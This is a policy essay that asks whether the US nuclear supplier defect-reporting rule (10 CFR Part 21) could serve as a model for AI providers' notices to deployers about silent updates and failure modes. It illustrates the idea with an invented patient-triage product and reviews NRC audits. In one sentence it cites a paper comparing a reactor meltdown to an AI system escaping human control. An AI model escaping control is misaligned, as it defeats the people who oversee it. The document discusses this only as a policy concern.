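# Nuclear supplier defect reporting as a model for AI provider notices to deployers

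## Suppliers, deployers and the duty to report defects

Companies that supply safety-related parts or services to American nuclear plants must by law tell the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, about serious faults in what they have sold. The rule is Part 21 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations ("Part 21"). A supplier that finds that a delivered part departs from the contract's technical requirements must determine whether the departure could endanger the public, or have someone else determine it. A departure that could endanger the public must be reported to the NRC.

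Companies that develop AI models are suppliers too. Other organisations build products on those models, so a fault or an unannounced change in a model carries over into the product. Whether a developer could owe these organisations something like the nuclear duty to report defects depends first on how closely they resemble a power plant buying a pump.

### Why the buyer depends on the supplier

A plant that buys a sealed relay can check that it switches. It cannot easily check the alloy of the contacts, and it has no way of knowing that the factory changed its solder or that three other plants have returned the same relay. The supplier has the drawings, the test results and the complaints of every customer, while each buyer sees only its own installation. If a fault affects one relay in a hundred, a buyer who owns two would take it for bad luck, but the company that made all hundred may see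 a pattern.

In October 1978, the NRC exempted suppliers of "commercial grade" items (roughly, ordinary parts not made specially for nuclear safety use) from defect reporting and left the reporting to whoever accepts such a part for a safety job. Two advocacy groups, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council, objected in their March 1979 *Comments on Amendments to 10 CFR Part 21 and Request for Amendment*, using a bolt as an example. If a bolt's safety function depends on the quality of its steel, somebody has to know which steel went into which batch and which batch the bolt came from. The bolt maker keeps those records, and without them the buyer would have to test the strength of every bolt.

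In their openly adversarial filing, they accuse the NRC's staff of misleading the commissioners, but the bolt argument does not depend on that accusation. The staff worried mainly that plants would struggle to get ordinary parts and that construction would slow down. The exemption still stands, and it complicates the AI comparison because providers sell most models much as a hardware firm sells catalogue parts, to almost anyone for almost any purpose.

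Suppliers may also lack information about how their parts are used. A bolt maker, for example, may not know whether its bolt holds up a handrail or a coolant pipe. Under Part 21, a supplier that cannot judge the safety significance of a fault must tell the purchaser, so that the purchaser can have it evaluated. This notice to the purchaser is the part of the nuclear procedure that most resembles an AI provider's notice to its customers. The formal defect report goes to the regulator instead.

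### Section 206 and the rule of 1977

The duty to report defects comes from section 206 of the U.S. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*. The Act abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory role to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC Management of Reporting Requirements Under 10 CFR Part 21* (1990) says that, according to the legislative history, Congress believed utilities typically learned of a fault inside a prefabricated component only when it forced a shutdown. Each day of lost generation at the time cost tens of thousands of dollars. Component failures accounted for more than half of the abnormal occurrences that nuclear plants reported in 1973. Safety was also a concern, and the committee behind the section thought the NRC needed information about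 defects as badly as the Consumer Product Safety Commission did.

Section 206 puts the duty on individual directors and responsible officers of firms that build, own, operate or supply components for a licensed facility. A director or officer who obtains "information reasonably indicating" a breach of a safety rule or a defect that "could create a substantial safety hazard" must notify the NRC immediately, unless he or she actually knows that the NRC has already been adequately informed. A director or officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to do so faces a civil penalty.

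The Senate's version had been harsher, with criminal penalties and liability for employees as well as officers. House and Senate negotiators dropped the criminal penalties and limited liability to "responsible" officers, according to their conference report in the White House file *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974). They also expected the NRC to adopt regulations promptly.

The NRC proposed a rule in March 1975, published the final text on 6 June 1977 and brought it fully into effect in January 1978. Staff held regional meetings in July 1977 to explain it, and enough people asked for written answers that the agency published them as *Remarks Presented (Questions/Answers Discussed) at Public Regional Meetings to Discuss Regulations* (1977). The rule itself, the NRC's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), defines the statute's key phrase, "substantial safety hazard", as a loss of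 safety function large enough to cause a major reduction in the protection of public health and safety. It also sets steps and time limits for getting from a suspected fault to a report.

### The AI supply chain

To illustrate the AI side, suppose a company called Larkfield sells medical clinics a tool that reads patients' messages and marks those that need an answer the same day. The tool uses a language model that another company developed, which Larkfield rents access to through a cloud platform.

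The developer of the model is the *provider*. The cloud platform is an *inference host*, a company that runs models made by others and charges for their use. Larkfield is the *deployer*, because it uses the model in its own product. The patient is the *affected person*, who has probably never heard of the provider and has no contract with it. The clinic is an extra link in this chain, between Larkfield and the patient. Many other deployers skip the host and buy directly from the provider through its API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

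*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) looked at nine providers and seven hosts and found that the same model behaved, or at least ran, differently depending on where a customer bought it. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI and Groq both serve OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but only Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock platform listed it until 10 September. If Larkfield's tool starts to malfunction, the cause may therefore lie with the host, and a duty that fell on the provider alone would not cover it.

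Like the relay maker, the provider has the design, the test results and complaints from many customers, but its knowledge is also incomplete. When it sells through a host, it may not know that Larkfield exists, let alone that a clinic relies on the model to spot emergencies.

### What can change after release

A company that serves a model over the internet can change it overnight, through retraining or in other ways, whereas a pump maker cannot remotely change a pump that a plant has installed. The table lists six layers that Abraham and Bucknall identify as open to change and gives an invented effect on Larkfield for each.

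| Layer | What it is | What a change might do to Larkfield's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learns in training, which further training can alter | The model ranks urgency differently |
| Numerical precision | How finely the computer stores those numbers; coarser storage is cheaper to run | Borderline messages tip the other way |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives ahead of each request | Answers get shorter and leave out the reason for the ranking |
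| Safety classifiers | Separate programs that screen requests and answers and can block them | The service blocks a message that mentions an overdose |
| Routing | Rules that send each request to one of several models | Long messages go to a weaker model |
| Retrieval | A search step that fetches documents for the model to use | The model reads an outdated guideline |

Abraham and Bucknall also list the tools a model can use, the computing budget for each answer and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads. They point out that governance frameworks mostly apply to a model's weights, although many changes happen in the layers around them.

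Deployers have some protection if they call a *snapshot*, a fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An *alias* is a stable name that the provider can point to a new snapshot at any time. The difference is easy to miss in a line of code. Abraham and Bucknall traced one alias, DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A deployer who wrote that name into its software at the start would have ended up running a quite different model without editing anything.

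Calling a snapshot guards against that, but not necessarily against a new classifier or routing rule placed in front of the same weights. As Abraham and Bucknall concede, nobody outside a closed service can tell directly whether a shift in behaviour comes from the model or from the system around it.

A *silent update* is a change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves and that the company making it does not publicly disclose. Under Abraham and Bucknall's working test, the disclosure must tie the change to a named version and an effective date, so a blog post about "general improvements" would fail. A private email to every affected customer would also fail, because Abraham and Bucknall are concerned with what outsiders can verify. That email might be nearly enough for a duty owed to deployers, so anyone who borrows the term should decide whether disclosure must reach the public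 or only deployers.

### Three things a notice might cover

The simplest case is a *planned behaviour change*. The provider decides to make its model more cautious about medical questions and knows when the new version will go live. Larkfield needs the date, a description of the change and enough time to run its own tests. The new version may be better on average and still break a tool that Larkfield tuned to the old one. Under the nuclear rules, this change might not count as a fault, because Part 21 starts from a "deviation", a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase contract.

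A *failure mode* is a repeatable way in which a model goes wrong under identifiable conditions, and it can exist even if the model has never been changed. Suppose the provider's testers find that the model tends to overlook a symptom when the patient mentions it after a long list of repeat prescriptions. The model has had this weakness since release, but Larkfield tested with short messages and never saw it. This is the closest AI equivalent of the defect in the sealed part, and a duty to report only updates would not cover it.

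Silent updates overlap with both. An update is silent if the provider doesn't disclose it, whether the change is a deliberate retuning, a lower-precision number format, or a mistake in a routing rule. A law can specify which changes a provider may make without telling anyone, but it cannot sensibly require notice of silent updates as a category, because an update with proper public notice is no longer silent. The hard case is a provider that makes a change it wrongly believes to be trivial, since a rule about announcing known changes in behaviour will not catch it.

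### Defect reports and incident reports

The 1974 Act separates defect reports, which concern harm that could happen, from incident reports, which concern something that has happened. Section 206 covers defects, while Section 208 requires the NRC to report to Congress every quarter on "abnormal occurrences", meaning unscheduled incidents or events that the NRC considers significant for public health or safety.

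Sixteen years later, the agency was still arguing about the distinction. NRC officials told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that if a defect report went unresolved, other programmes would still catch a substantial hazard. They named inspections, plants' event reports and the immediate notifications that operating reactors must make. The Office accepted that these programmes existed but found that they tended to be reactive, whereas section 206 is meant to find defects before they put the public at risk. That seems right, at least for event reports, which plants file only after something has happened.

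In Larkfield's case, an incident report would follow after a patient with chest pain waited two days for a reply. A defect report could go out weeks earlier, when the provider's testers find the problem with long messages. The clinic or Larkfield is likely to see the incident first, while the provider is better placed to see the defect. A defect may cause many incidents or none, and an incident may occur without a defect, such as when a clerk ignores a correct warning.

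A provider will often learn of a failure mode because something went wrong at one deployer. That incident is also evidence of a defect that could affect all the other deployers, but incident reporting alone does not guarantee that they will be warned.

### Whether anyone has proposed this for AI

An initial search found no proposal to apply Part 21 itself to AI. This is weak evidence that none exists, but the idea is not prominent.

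*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. It compares a reactor meltdown to an AI system that escapes human control, and draws lessons about company governance, liability for harm done by third parties, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the industry must pay after an accident. Its nuclear case study does not discuss component suppliers' duty to report defects. The closest equivalent in the paper is from cybersecurity, where it points to coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities and a developer's duty to patch.

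Abraham and Bucknall approach the issue through the supply chain and want providers to disclose changes after release. They cite aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices as precedents, but say they are not arguing that AI carries identical risks. Someone arguing for borrowing Part 21 could likewise avoid claiming that a chatbot is as dangerous as a reactor. The argument requires only that the buyer of a model, like the buyer of a sealed relay, tends to learn of faults late, and through use rather than from the supplier.

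## How a nuclear supplier evaluates and reports a defect

Part 21 sets out a fixed sequence of steps between a suspected fault and a report to the NRC. Suppose the maker of the sealed relay sells it to a nuclear plant under a contract that specifies the solder alloy. On 18 May 2026, a factory technician notices that one batch shipped with a cheaper alloy. A few definitions mostly determine whether the NRC or the plant hears of this, and how soon.

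### Who has the duty

Part 21 covers companies that hold or seek an NRC licence or NRC approval for a reactor design, build nuclear facilities, or supply "basic components". It also binds their directors and "responsible officers", meaning people with executive authority over the work in question.

At a nuclear power plant, a basic component is a part that affects at least one of three safety functions: keeping the reactor's coolant sealed in, shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down, or preventing or limiting an accident that could expose people outside the plant to radiation. The term also covers safety-related services such as design, analysis, testing and consulting, so an engineering firm that only calculates whether a pipe support will survive an earthquake is a supplier of basic components.

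Suppliers learn of the duty from their contracts. Section 21.31 requires every company subject to Part 21 to state in its purchase contracts for basic components that Part 21 applies. The plant puts this clause in its order to the relay maker. If the relay maker buys a coil assembly as a basic component, it must put the same clause in that order, so the duty passes down the supply chain.

A plant operator meets its Part 21 duty if it evaluates a problem and reports it under the NRC's rules on plant events. The holder of a construction permit can do the same under a parallel rule, section 50.55(e). Part 21 places the greatest burden on suppliers, which usually hold no licence and so cannot use either route.

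### Deviation and discovery

The process begins with a deviation from the purchase contract. Because the relay contract names an alloy, the wrong alloy is a deviation even if every relay works perfectly. Had the contract required only that the relay switch within a certain time, the same substitution might not count. A vague contract therefore shrinks the duty. (A breach of the Atomic Energy Act or of an NRC rule, order or licence can also start the process if it relates to a substantial safety hazard. It then follows the same steps.)

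The time limits run from *discovery*, which the NRC defines as "the completion of the documentation first identifying the existence of a deviation" that might be associated with a substantial safety hazard. If the quality department completes the form that records the wrong alloy on 1 June, discovery happens on that date, not on 18 May, when the technician made the observation. Part 21 does not limit the number of days between the observation and the form.

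A decent argument for starting the clock from a dated document is that an inspector can check the date, whereas people will disagree about when somebody first suspected a problem. But a company with slow paperwork gets more time. Testers at an AI developer might discuss an odd result in a chat channel for weeks before anyone opens a formal ticket, so if the definition were copied, the clock might not start until most of the period that matters had passed.

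### Evaluation

The supplier must next evaluate whether the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard. It must do this "as soon as practicable" and within 60 days of discovery. The relay maker's engineers would want to know what the relay controls, how heat and age affect the cheaper solder, and whether a failed joint could stop an emergency pump from starting.

They must judge the hazard as if the deviation were "to remain uncorrected". Under that wording, the relay maker cannot avoid a report simply by shipping replacements quickly.

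If the engineers conclude that the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard, it is a *defect* and the company must report it. If they conclude that it could not, Part 21 doesn't require the company to tell anyone. The relay maker keeps its evaluation on file for five years, and the plant may never learn that its relays contain the wrong solder. This is tolerable as long as the supplier's engineers are right about how the plant uses the part.

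If a supplier cannot finish its evaluation within 60 days, it must send the NRC a written interim report within that period, describing the deviation and giving a date by which it will finish. Part 21 does not limit how late that date can be.

The word "defect" also covers more than faulty deliveries. Its main meaning is a deviation in a basic component that the supplier has delivered, so a bad batch still on the factory's shelves does not qualify. Four further meanings cover:

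- installing, using or operating a component that contains a defect;
- a hazardous deviation in part of a facility, once the builder has offered that part to the purchaser for acceptance;
- a condition involving a basic component that could contribute to exceeding a safety limit in the plant's operating licence;
- a hazardous error or omission in a reactor design that the NRC has certified or approved.

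The last two meanings can apply even to a component that matches its purchase contract exactly, because the order or the design may have been wrong. They are the closest Part 21 comes to the failure mode in Larkfield's tool, where the model overlooks a symptom at the end of a long message, although nobody promised that it would not. Both meanings still rely on a written standard, either a licence or an approved design, and a general-purpose language model has no obvious counterpart to either.

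### From the evaluation to the NRC

Once the evaluation shows a defect, the supplier has five working days to inform a director or responsible officer. The company must then give the NRC's Operations Center a first notice within two days and send a written report within 30 days. Both periods start when the director or officer receives the information.

For the relay maker, the latest permissible dates would be these:

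| Date in 2026 | Days after discovery | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 June | 0 | The quality department completes the document identifying the deviation |
| Friday 31 July | 60 | Engineers finish the evaluation and find a defect |
| Friday 7 August | 67 | A director or responsible officer learns of it |
| Sunday 9 August | 69 | The company gives the NRC its first notice |
| Sunday 6 September | 97 | The company sends the written report |

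The five working days take seven calendar days because of the weekend, and a public holiday would add another day. The two-day limit has no exception for weekends, and the Operations Center answers calls around the clock. Under Part 21, fax is still the preferred method for the first notice, followed by a call to check that the fax arrived.

So the supplier could meet every deadline and the NRC might still not hear of the solder until about ten weeks after discovery, which is 83 days after the technician noticed the wrong alloy. An interim report would alert the agency by day 60, but it would also let the supplier finish the evaluation and the final report well after the dates in the table.

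The table shows outer limits. A director may have to act sooner, because the duty to notify the NRC depends on "information reasonably indicating" a defect, not a finished evaluation. A director who sees a test result on day 20 that strongly indicates a defect would struggle to justify waiting for the engineers to finish on day 60.

Part 21 appears to contain a cross-reference error that anyone copying the text should avoid repeating. It ties the two-day limit to the paragraph on evaluating deviations, but the 30-day limit to the paragraph on informing a director. The NRC's parallel rule for newer types of reactor licence, section 53.605, ties both limits to the paragraph on informing a director.

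The NRC added several of these limits through amendments that took effect on 29 October 1991. *Information Notice No. 91-76* (NRC, 1991) lists the changes, which were based on the agency's experience with the earlier rules. The amendments introduced a time limit for evaluating a potential defect. For more than thirteen years before that, suppliers had no fixed date by which to decide whether they had a defect, which weakened the duty to report because a company could study a problem indefinitely. The amendments also gave suppliers a deadline for passing information to purchasers and set the same limits for first and written notices under Part 21 and section 50.55(e).

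### What customers hear

Part 21 expressly requires a supplier to tell its customers about a problem only when the supplier has found a deviation but cannot evaluate it (section 21.21(b)).

If the relay maker decides on Wednesday 10 June that it cannot judge the hazard, it must inform the purchasers or affected licensees within five working days, by 17 June. The plant then carries out the evaluation under the same procedure. It seems to get its own 60 days, because the period runs from discovery and the plant's own paperwork would establish the discovery date. Section 21.21(b) sets no separate deadline for the supplier to decide that it cannot judge the hazard.

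Part 21 requires a relay maker that can evaluate a possible defect itself to tell its customers less than one that can't. If it does the evaluation and finds a defect, it reports to the NRC. The written report must describe any advice about the defect that the company has given, is giving or will give to purchasers or licensees, but Part 21 doesn't require the company to give any. A supplier that reported no advice would invite awkward questions, and the NRC can demand more information. Most suppliers would presumably also warn their customers for commercial reasons or because their contracts oblige them to.

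If lawmakers copied this arrangement for AI, Larkfield's provider could discover the problem with long messages, evaluate it competently, report it to a government office and never tell Larkfield. A duty meant to protect deployers would have to require providers to notify customers as a general rule, not only when they cannot work out a defect's consequences themselves.

Part 21 also excuses duplicate work. Section 206 makes an exception to reporting for a defect that the NRC already knows about, and Part 21 extends that exception to the evaluation, provided that the earlier notice was in writing. This saves effort when a plant and its supplier find the same fault. It is reasonable to treat one report to the regulator as enough when a single agency oversees every user of the part, but deployers of an AI model have no such common supervisor.

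### The written report and the records behind it

The written report must contain the following, as far as the company knows it:

- the name and address of the person reporting;
- the facility, activity or component with the defect, and the firm that built or supplied it;
- the nature of the defect and the safety hazard it could create;
- the date on which the company obtained the information;
- the number and location of the affected components, including those it is still making or may yet supply;
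- the corrective action, who is responsible for it and how long it will take;
- any advice to purchasers or licensees.

A further item applies only to early site permits, by which the NRC approves a location before anyone applies to build there.

The list is short and mostly factual. The relay maker would have to explain that joints in one batch may crack when heated, say what that could disable, and state how many relays from the batch it sold and to which plants. Writing only that "the relay may fail" would not satisfy the list.

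A supplier can answer the last question only if it has kept track of its customers. Suppliers must keep a record of the purchasers of each basic component for ten years after delivery, and copies of any notices to purchasers for five years. Companies that provide a certified or approved reactor design must keep their list of purchasers for 15 years. The NRC may inspect the records, the premises, the components, and any advice the supplier gave on installing or maintaining them.

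Suppliers must keep records of their buyers for ten years, which is not long in this industry. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) quotes the NRC as saying that most American reactors have already run for more than 40 years. A relay could easily still be in use after its supplier is no longer required to keep a record of who bought it. An AI provider could easily store its buyers' names, because models stay on sale for a few years at most, but a provider that sells through an inference host may never have had those names.

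To inform employees, companies must post Part 21, section 206, and their own procedures in a conspicuous place at their American premises. If posting everything is impractical, they may post section 206 with a notice that names the person who takes reports. Anyone may report a suspected defect directly to the NRC, which will withhold that person's identity as far as the law allows.

### Catalogue parts and dedication

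Suppliers of commercial grade items do not have to make these reports. For a nuclear power plant, a *commercial grade item* is a part that affects a safety function but was not designed and made as a basic component. For most other nuclear facilities, it is a part that has no specification unique to nuclear work, has uses elsewhere, and is ordered from the manufacturer's catalogue or a similar published description.

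Before a plant can use such a part as a basic component, a company must *dedicate* it. Under the NRC's procedure, the company identifies the part's critical characteristics, which are the features of design, material and performance that, once checked, give reasonable assurance that the part will do its safety job. It then verifies them by inspection, testing or analysis after delivery. If those checks are not enough, it can also survey the manufacturer's quality controls, watch production at agreed stopping points in the factory, or study the part's performance history. The whole process must follow appendix B to Part 50, the NRC's quality assurance rules for nuclear plants. Dedication is complete when the company designates the part for use as a basic component.

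The manufacturer, the plant or an independent firm can dedicate an item, and whoever does so must evaluate deviations, report defects and keep auditable records. If the relay were a catalogue item that the plant had dedicated, its manufacturer could knowingly switch solder without owing anyone a report under Part 21, and the plant would have to catch the change itself.

If AI rules copied the exemption exactly, a provider that sells its model like a catalogue part would have no duty to report defects. Larkfield would take on that duty by testing the model and approving it for sorting patients' messages.

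The definition of "commercial grade" for power plants partly answers this. It excludes any part that the maker has to inspect during design and manufacture to be sure of catching defects, because a buyer cannot verify one or more of its critical characteristics afterwards. By analogy, a provider could not claim the exemption for a model whose safety-relevant behaviour customers cannot establish by testing the finished product. People could dispute how many models fit that description, but few deployers could claim to have tested one exhaustively.

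### Penalties

Section 21.61 repeats the civil penalty in section 206 for directors and responsible officers who "knowingly and consciously" fail to notify, and takes the amount from the Atomic Energy Act. This test protects a director whose staff never passed the information on, so the five-day step matters because it gets the information to someone who can be liable for ignoring it. A director may have someone else send the notice but remains responsible for it.

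Licensees, and companies that seek or hold NRC approval for a design, are more exposed to civil penalties. They face them for failing to notify or for breaking any other applicable requirement of Part 21, and the part of section 21.61 that covers them contains no express knowledge requirement. The NRC can also take enforcement action against a dedicating company for failing to identify and evaluate deviations, report defects or keep records.

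The Atomic Energy Act also provides criminal sanctions for wilfully violating certain NRC regulations, or for attempting or conspiring to do so, even though congressional negotiators removed criminal liability from section 206 in 1974. Section 21.62, which dates from 1992, confirms that these regulations include the requirements on notification, contract clauses, inspections and records.

### Changes in 2026

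The NRC amended Part 21 to account for Part 53, a new set of licensing rules meant to suit reactors of any technology. It published the amendments on 30 March 2026, and they took effect in April. Most of the changes since the NRC's February 2026 text add Part 53 to lists of licences. For plants under Part 53, the definition of a basic component now refers to "safety-related" structures, systems and components. The time limits did not change, and eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect*, the government's online text of section 21.21, still included them on 10 July 2026.

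Section 53.605 gives companies that build or manufacture reactors under Part 53 a similar reporting duty with the same deadlines. It allows notice by email and requires companies to keep their records for longer. It also makes a significant breakdown in quality assurance reportable if the breakdown could have produced a defect, even if it did not. A comparable rule for AI would cover a provider that discovers its safety tests had silently failed to run for a month, even if the model later turned out to have no defect.

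Section 21.4 of Part 21 will expire on 8 January 2027 unless the NRC extends it, which it can do by up to five years at a time after inviting public comment. Under this section, only a written interpretation by the NRC's General Counsel binds the agency, unless the Commission has authorised another in writing. The NRC added the expiry date in December 2025. In a related proposal published the same day, the NRC (2025) attributed such conditional expiry dates to Executive Order 14270, on cutting back energy regulation. If section 21.4 lapses, the duties to evaluate and report defects will stay the same, but companies will lose a clear statement of whose interpretation of those duties binds the NRC.

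Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, could change more because it directs the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. No rule finalised under it by early December 2026 appears to alter Part 21 or appendix B. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the first major reactor rule under the order was finalised in October. The rule lets applicants use test data from Department of Energy and Department of War demonstration reactors, and its text amends only Parts 50 and 53.

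Three proposals go further, and none of them appears to be final yet:

- **Microreactors (May 2026).** NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) would amend Part 21 and create a separate set of defect-reporting rules for small reactors. It would also let applicants define "basic component" for themselves. Since suppliers owe reports only on basic components, an applicant's definition would help decide which suppliers have a duty at all. The executive order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule.
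- **Quality assurance (July 2026).** NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would add an appendix T as a voluntary alternative to appendix B, and would remove the NRC's oversight of suppliers "when appropriate". Part 21 is not among the parts it would amend. Yet Part 21 defines basic components as items made under appendix B or dedicated under it, so the status of a part made under appendix T would need sorting out.
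- **Defect reporting (September 2026).** The proposal most likely to affect the procedure described here would "clarify and update defect and noncompliance reporting requirements", according to gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*. Part 21 is on the list of affected regulations in HPS's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026), which the Health Physics Society compiled for its members. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) gives 9 November as the closing date for comments and complains that the notice offers few specifics. Anyone planning to borrow Part 21's definitions or deadlines should check docket NRC-2025-1138 first.

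## How well the nuclear rule has been followed

Plants and suppliers have followed Part 21 unevenly. The best evidence comes from the NRC's inspector general, an internal auditor whose staff reviewed defect reporting in 2010, 2011 and 2022. Most of the problems at plants stem from a change the NRC made in 1991 to reduce their paperwork.

### The 2011 audit

The fullest study of plants' compliance is the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011), which examined whether the operators of the 104 reactors then running were reporting defects in installed equipment. Between July and December 2010, the auditors interviewed NRC staff and selected plant operators, and read a year of plant event reports and the control room logs of three reactors.

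Event reports often name the part that failed, so they are a good place to look for defects that nobody reported as defects. NRC staff searched the event reports from December 2009 to September 2010 and found 24 that had Part 21 implications but that the plants had not reported under Part 21.

The auditors ran their own search, covering June 2009 to June 2010. They found 11 event reports that described an apparent defect but gave no sign that the plant had evaluated or reported it under Part 21. The auditors showed all 11 to NRC staff, who agreed with them on five. The staff rejected the others or could not judge them from what the plants had written.

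The two searches overlap by seven months, so their totals can't simply be added together. Both could find only defects that had already led to an event report, so the NRC at least knew that something had broken. Defects that never caused a reportable event are more worrying, and event reports cannot reveal them. The control room logs give some indication of how many there might be. For every failure of a safety-related component that plants reported, the auditors found several that fell below the threshold for an event report. However, the logs they checked covered three reactors over three months, and not every failed part was defective to begin with.

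The interviews are stronger evidence. The NRC stations inspectors at each plant, and four of the seven senior inspectors the auditors interviewed said that operators would check whether a defective part had caused a reportable event and stop there if it had not. Some operators said much the same about themselves. As standard practice, operators of at least 28% of the fleet, or about 29 reactors, reported defects only when an event rule also required a report.

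The auditors also charted how many Part 21 reports plants filed each year. Plants filed 22 in 1998, 10 in 1999, 6 in 2000, 16 in 2001 and one in 2002, then between three and eight in each year from 2003 to 2009. The chart separately counts defects that plants reported in event reports. There appear to have been 21 of these in 1998 and no more than five in any later year.

For at least eight years, the NRC had imposed no civil penalty and taken no significant enforcement action against a plant operator for failing to report a defect. Inspectors had found possible violations, but the agency delayed issuing citations while it worked out what its rule meant, and one case had been open for two years. The NRC had a procedure for inspecting defect reporting, but inspectors had no reason to use it under the routine inspection programme.

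### How "could" became "did"

Nuclear plants have backup equipment, so if one emergency pump fails, another should take over. The event reporting rules (sections 50.72 and 50.73 of Title 10) therefore do not require a plant to report the failure of a single component if redundant equipment in the same system was available and working.

Suppose the pump failed because of the badly soldered relay from the previous section. The second pump started normally, so the event rules require no report. But the second pump may well have a relay from the same batch. The test under Part 21 is whether the bad solder *could* create a substantial safety hazard, and here it plainly could.

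In 1991, the NRC amended Part 21 so that plants would not have to report the same problem twice. According to the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Basis to Clarify 10 CFR Part 21* (2012), the staff meant to excuse a plant from reporting a defect under Part 21 if it had already reported an event the defect caused. The plant would still have to evaluate every other deviation and report any that could be hazardous.

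The amendment was less clear. By its wording, "evaluation of potential defects and appropriate reporting" under the event rules satisfies Part 21, which leaves open whether an evaluation is enough when no report follows. The NRC answered this wrongly in the notice it published with the amendment, stating that if the event turned out not to be reportable, "then the obligations of Part 21 are met by the evaluation".

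The NRC's October 2000 revision of its event reporting guide made matters worse. The 115-page guide covered Part 21 in three paragraphs. According to those paragraphs, the only defects that might fall under Part 21 but not the event rules would be in "parts on the shelf", meaning spares the plant had not yet installed.

An operator who had read all this could close the file on the failed pump in good faith. Some NRC inspectors read the rule the same way, and one told the auditors that Part 21 was more the supplier's job than the plant's. The 1974 Act covers defects that could create a hazard, but many plants reported only those that had already caused an event.

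Reports fell steeply after 2001, which makes the 2000 guide a more plausible cause than the 1991 amendment. The auditors do not link the fall to the guide, though, and yearly counts this small can fall for other reasons.

If AI providers are given a duty to report defects, those that must already report serious incidents will probably ask for the exemption the NRC granted in 1991, so that they don't have to report the same fault twice. That request is reasonable. But if the drafters copy the NRC's wording, Larkfield's provider could investigate the problem with long messages, learn that a nurse had caught every missed message in time, conclude that no reportable incident had occurred, and tell nobody. The exemption should apply only when the provider has sent a report that describes the defect.

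### Suppliers

Suppliers also did poorly, and they could not use an event rule as an excuse. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Vendor Inspection Program* (2010) reviewed the 57 reports that the NRC had issued on supplier inspections between January 2006 and March 2010. In 32 of them, inspectors cited at least one violation of Part 21.

That is more than half, but the sample leans towards bad cases because the NRC inspects some suppliers after their parts have failed or someone has complained. A violation can also be a flaw in a company's written procedure rather than a missed report, so the figure doesn't show how many suppliers were hiding defects. Many were confused about when to report. One quality manager told the auditors that a customer had criticised his company for filing a report it shouldn't have, and then for not filing one it should have.

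The NRC's office for new reactors, which ran the routine inspections, did not know how many suppliers there were, so it could not work out what share of them complied.

NRC staff described two further problems in their 2012 draft. The first concerns suppliers that cannot evaluate a deviation and must pass it to their customers. Some sent an email that mentioned a departure from the contract but didn't identify it as a deviation, so the customer might not realise that it needed evaluating.

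The rule also has a gap, because a plant that finds a deviation and decides it is harmless in its own use does not have to tell the supplier. Another plant may have installed the same part where a failure would be dangerous, and the supplier will not know to check unless someone reports the deviation. Staff considered requiring plants to report these deviations to suppliers, but expected the extra burden to bring "minimal safety gains" and preferred to encourage reporting as good practice. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the same document's warning that the gap could leave substantial hazards unreported.

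In the AI equivalent, Larkfield might notice that the model overlooks symptoms at the end of long messages and start splitting long messages into shorter ones. Its own tool would then work, but the provider and the provider's other customers would never learn of the problem.

### Guidance instead of a new rule

The 2011 auditors recommended that the NRC revise Part 21 to fully match the 1974 Act, and that it quickly issue interim guidance. They also asked it to correct the event reporting guide, update the questions and answers it published in 1977, and add defect reporting to routine plant inspections.

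At first, the NRC seemed likely to revise the rule. In the 2012 draft, staff proposed rewording the 1991 provision. They also described an interim position they had already given to the commissioners' assistants. Under that position, a plant met its Part 21 duty if its evaluation under the event rules led to a report. Otherwise, it still had to make sure that the evaluation satisfied Part 21.

The NRC proposed deleting the Part 21 passage from its event reporting guide. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, objected to losing "beneficial guidance" and argued that some of the agency's other changes went beyond the existing rules and would need a rule change (Earls, 2011, *NEI Comments on Draft NUREG-1022, Revision 3*). The NRC still left the passage out of the final guide.

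Three years later, the NEI wanted no rule change. It had written a manual on Part 21, NEI 14-09, and asked the NRC to endorse it. Earls (2014), in *Submittal of NEI 14-09, Guidelines for Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21*, told the agency that guidance could resolve every issue it had identified and avoid an "unnecessary" rulemaking.

The NRC dropped its revision of Part 21, as the NEI had wanted. NRC staff put the revision on a "shed list" of work to cut during an efficiency drive, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into Counterfeit, Fraudulent, and Suspect Items* (2022), and the Commission agreed in April 2016. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* for the replacement guidance reports the Commission's view that there was no basis for revising the rule. It also refers to "many repetitive problems" in how plants and suppliers were applying the rule.

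The NRC endorsed NEI 14-09 in April 2018 through a guide of its own, *Evaluating Deviations and Reporting Defects and Noncompliance Under 10 CFR Part 21*, which is number 1.234 in its series of regulatory guides. Companies may use this guidance or find another way to comply. The guide acknowledges that earlier workshops and notices explaining Part 21 had not reduced the number of violations that inspectors found.

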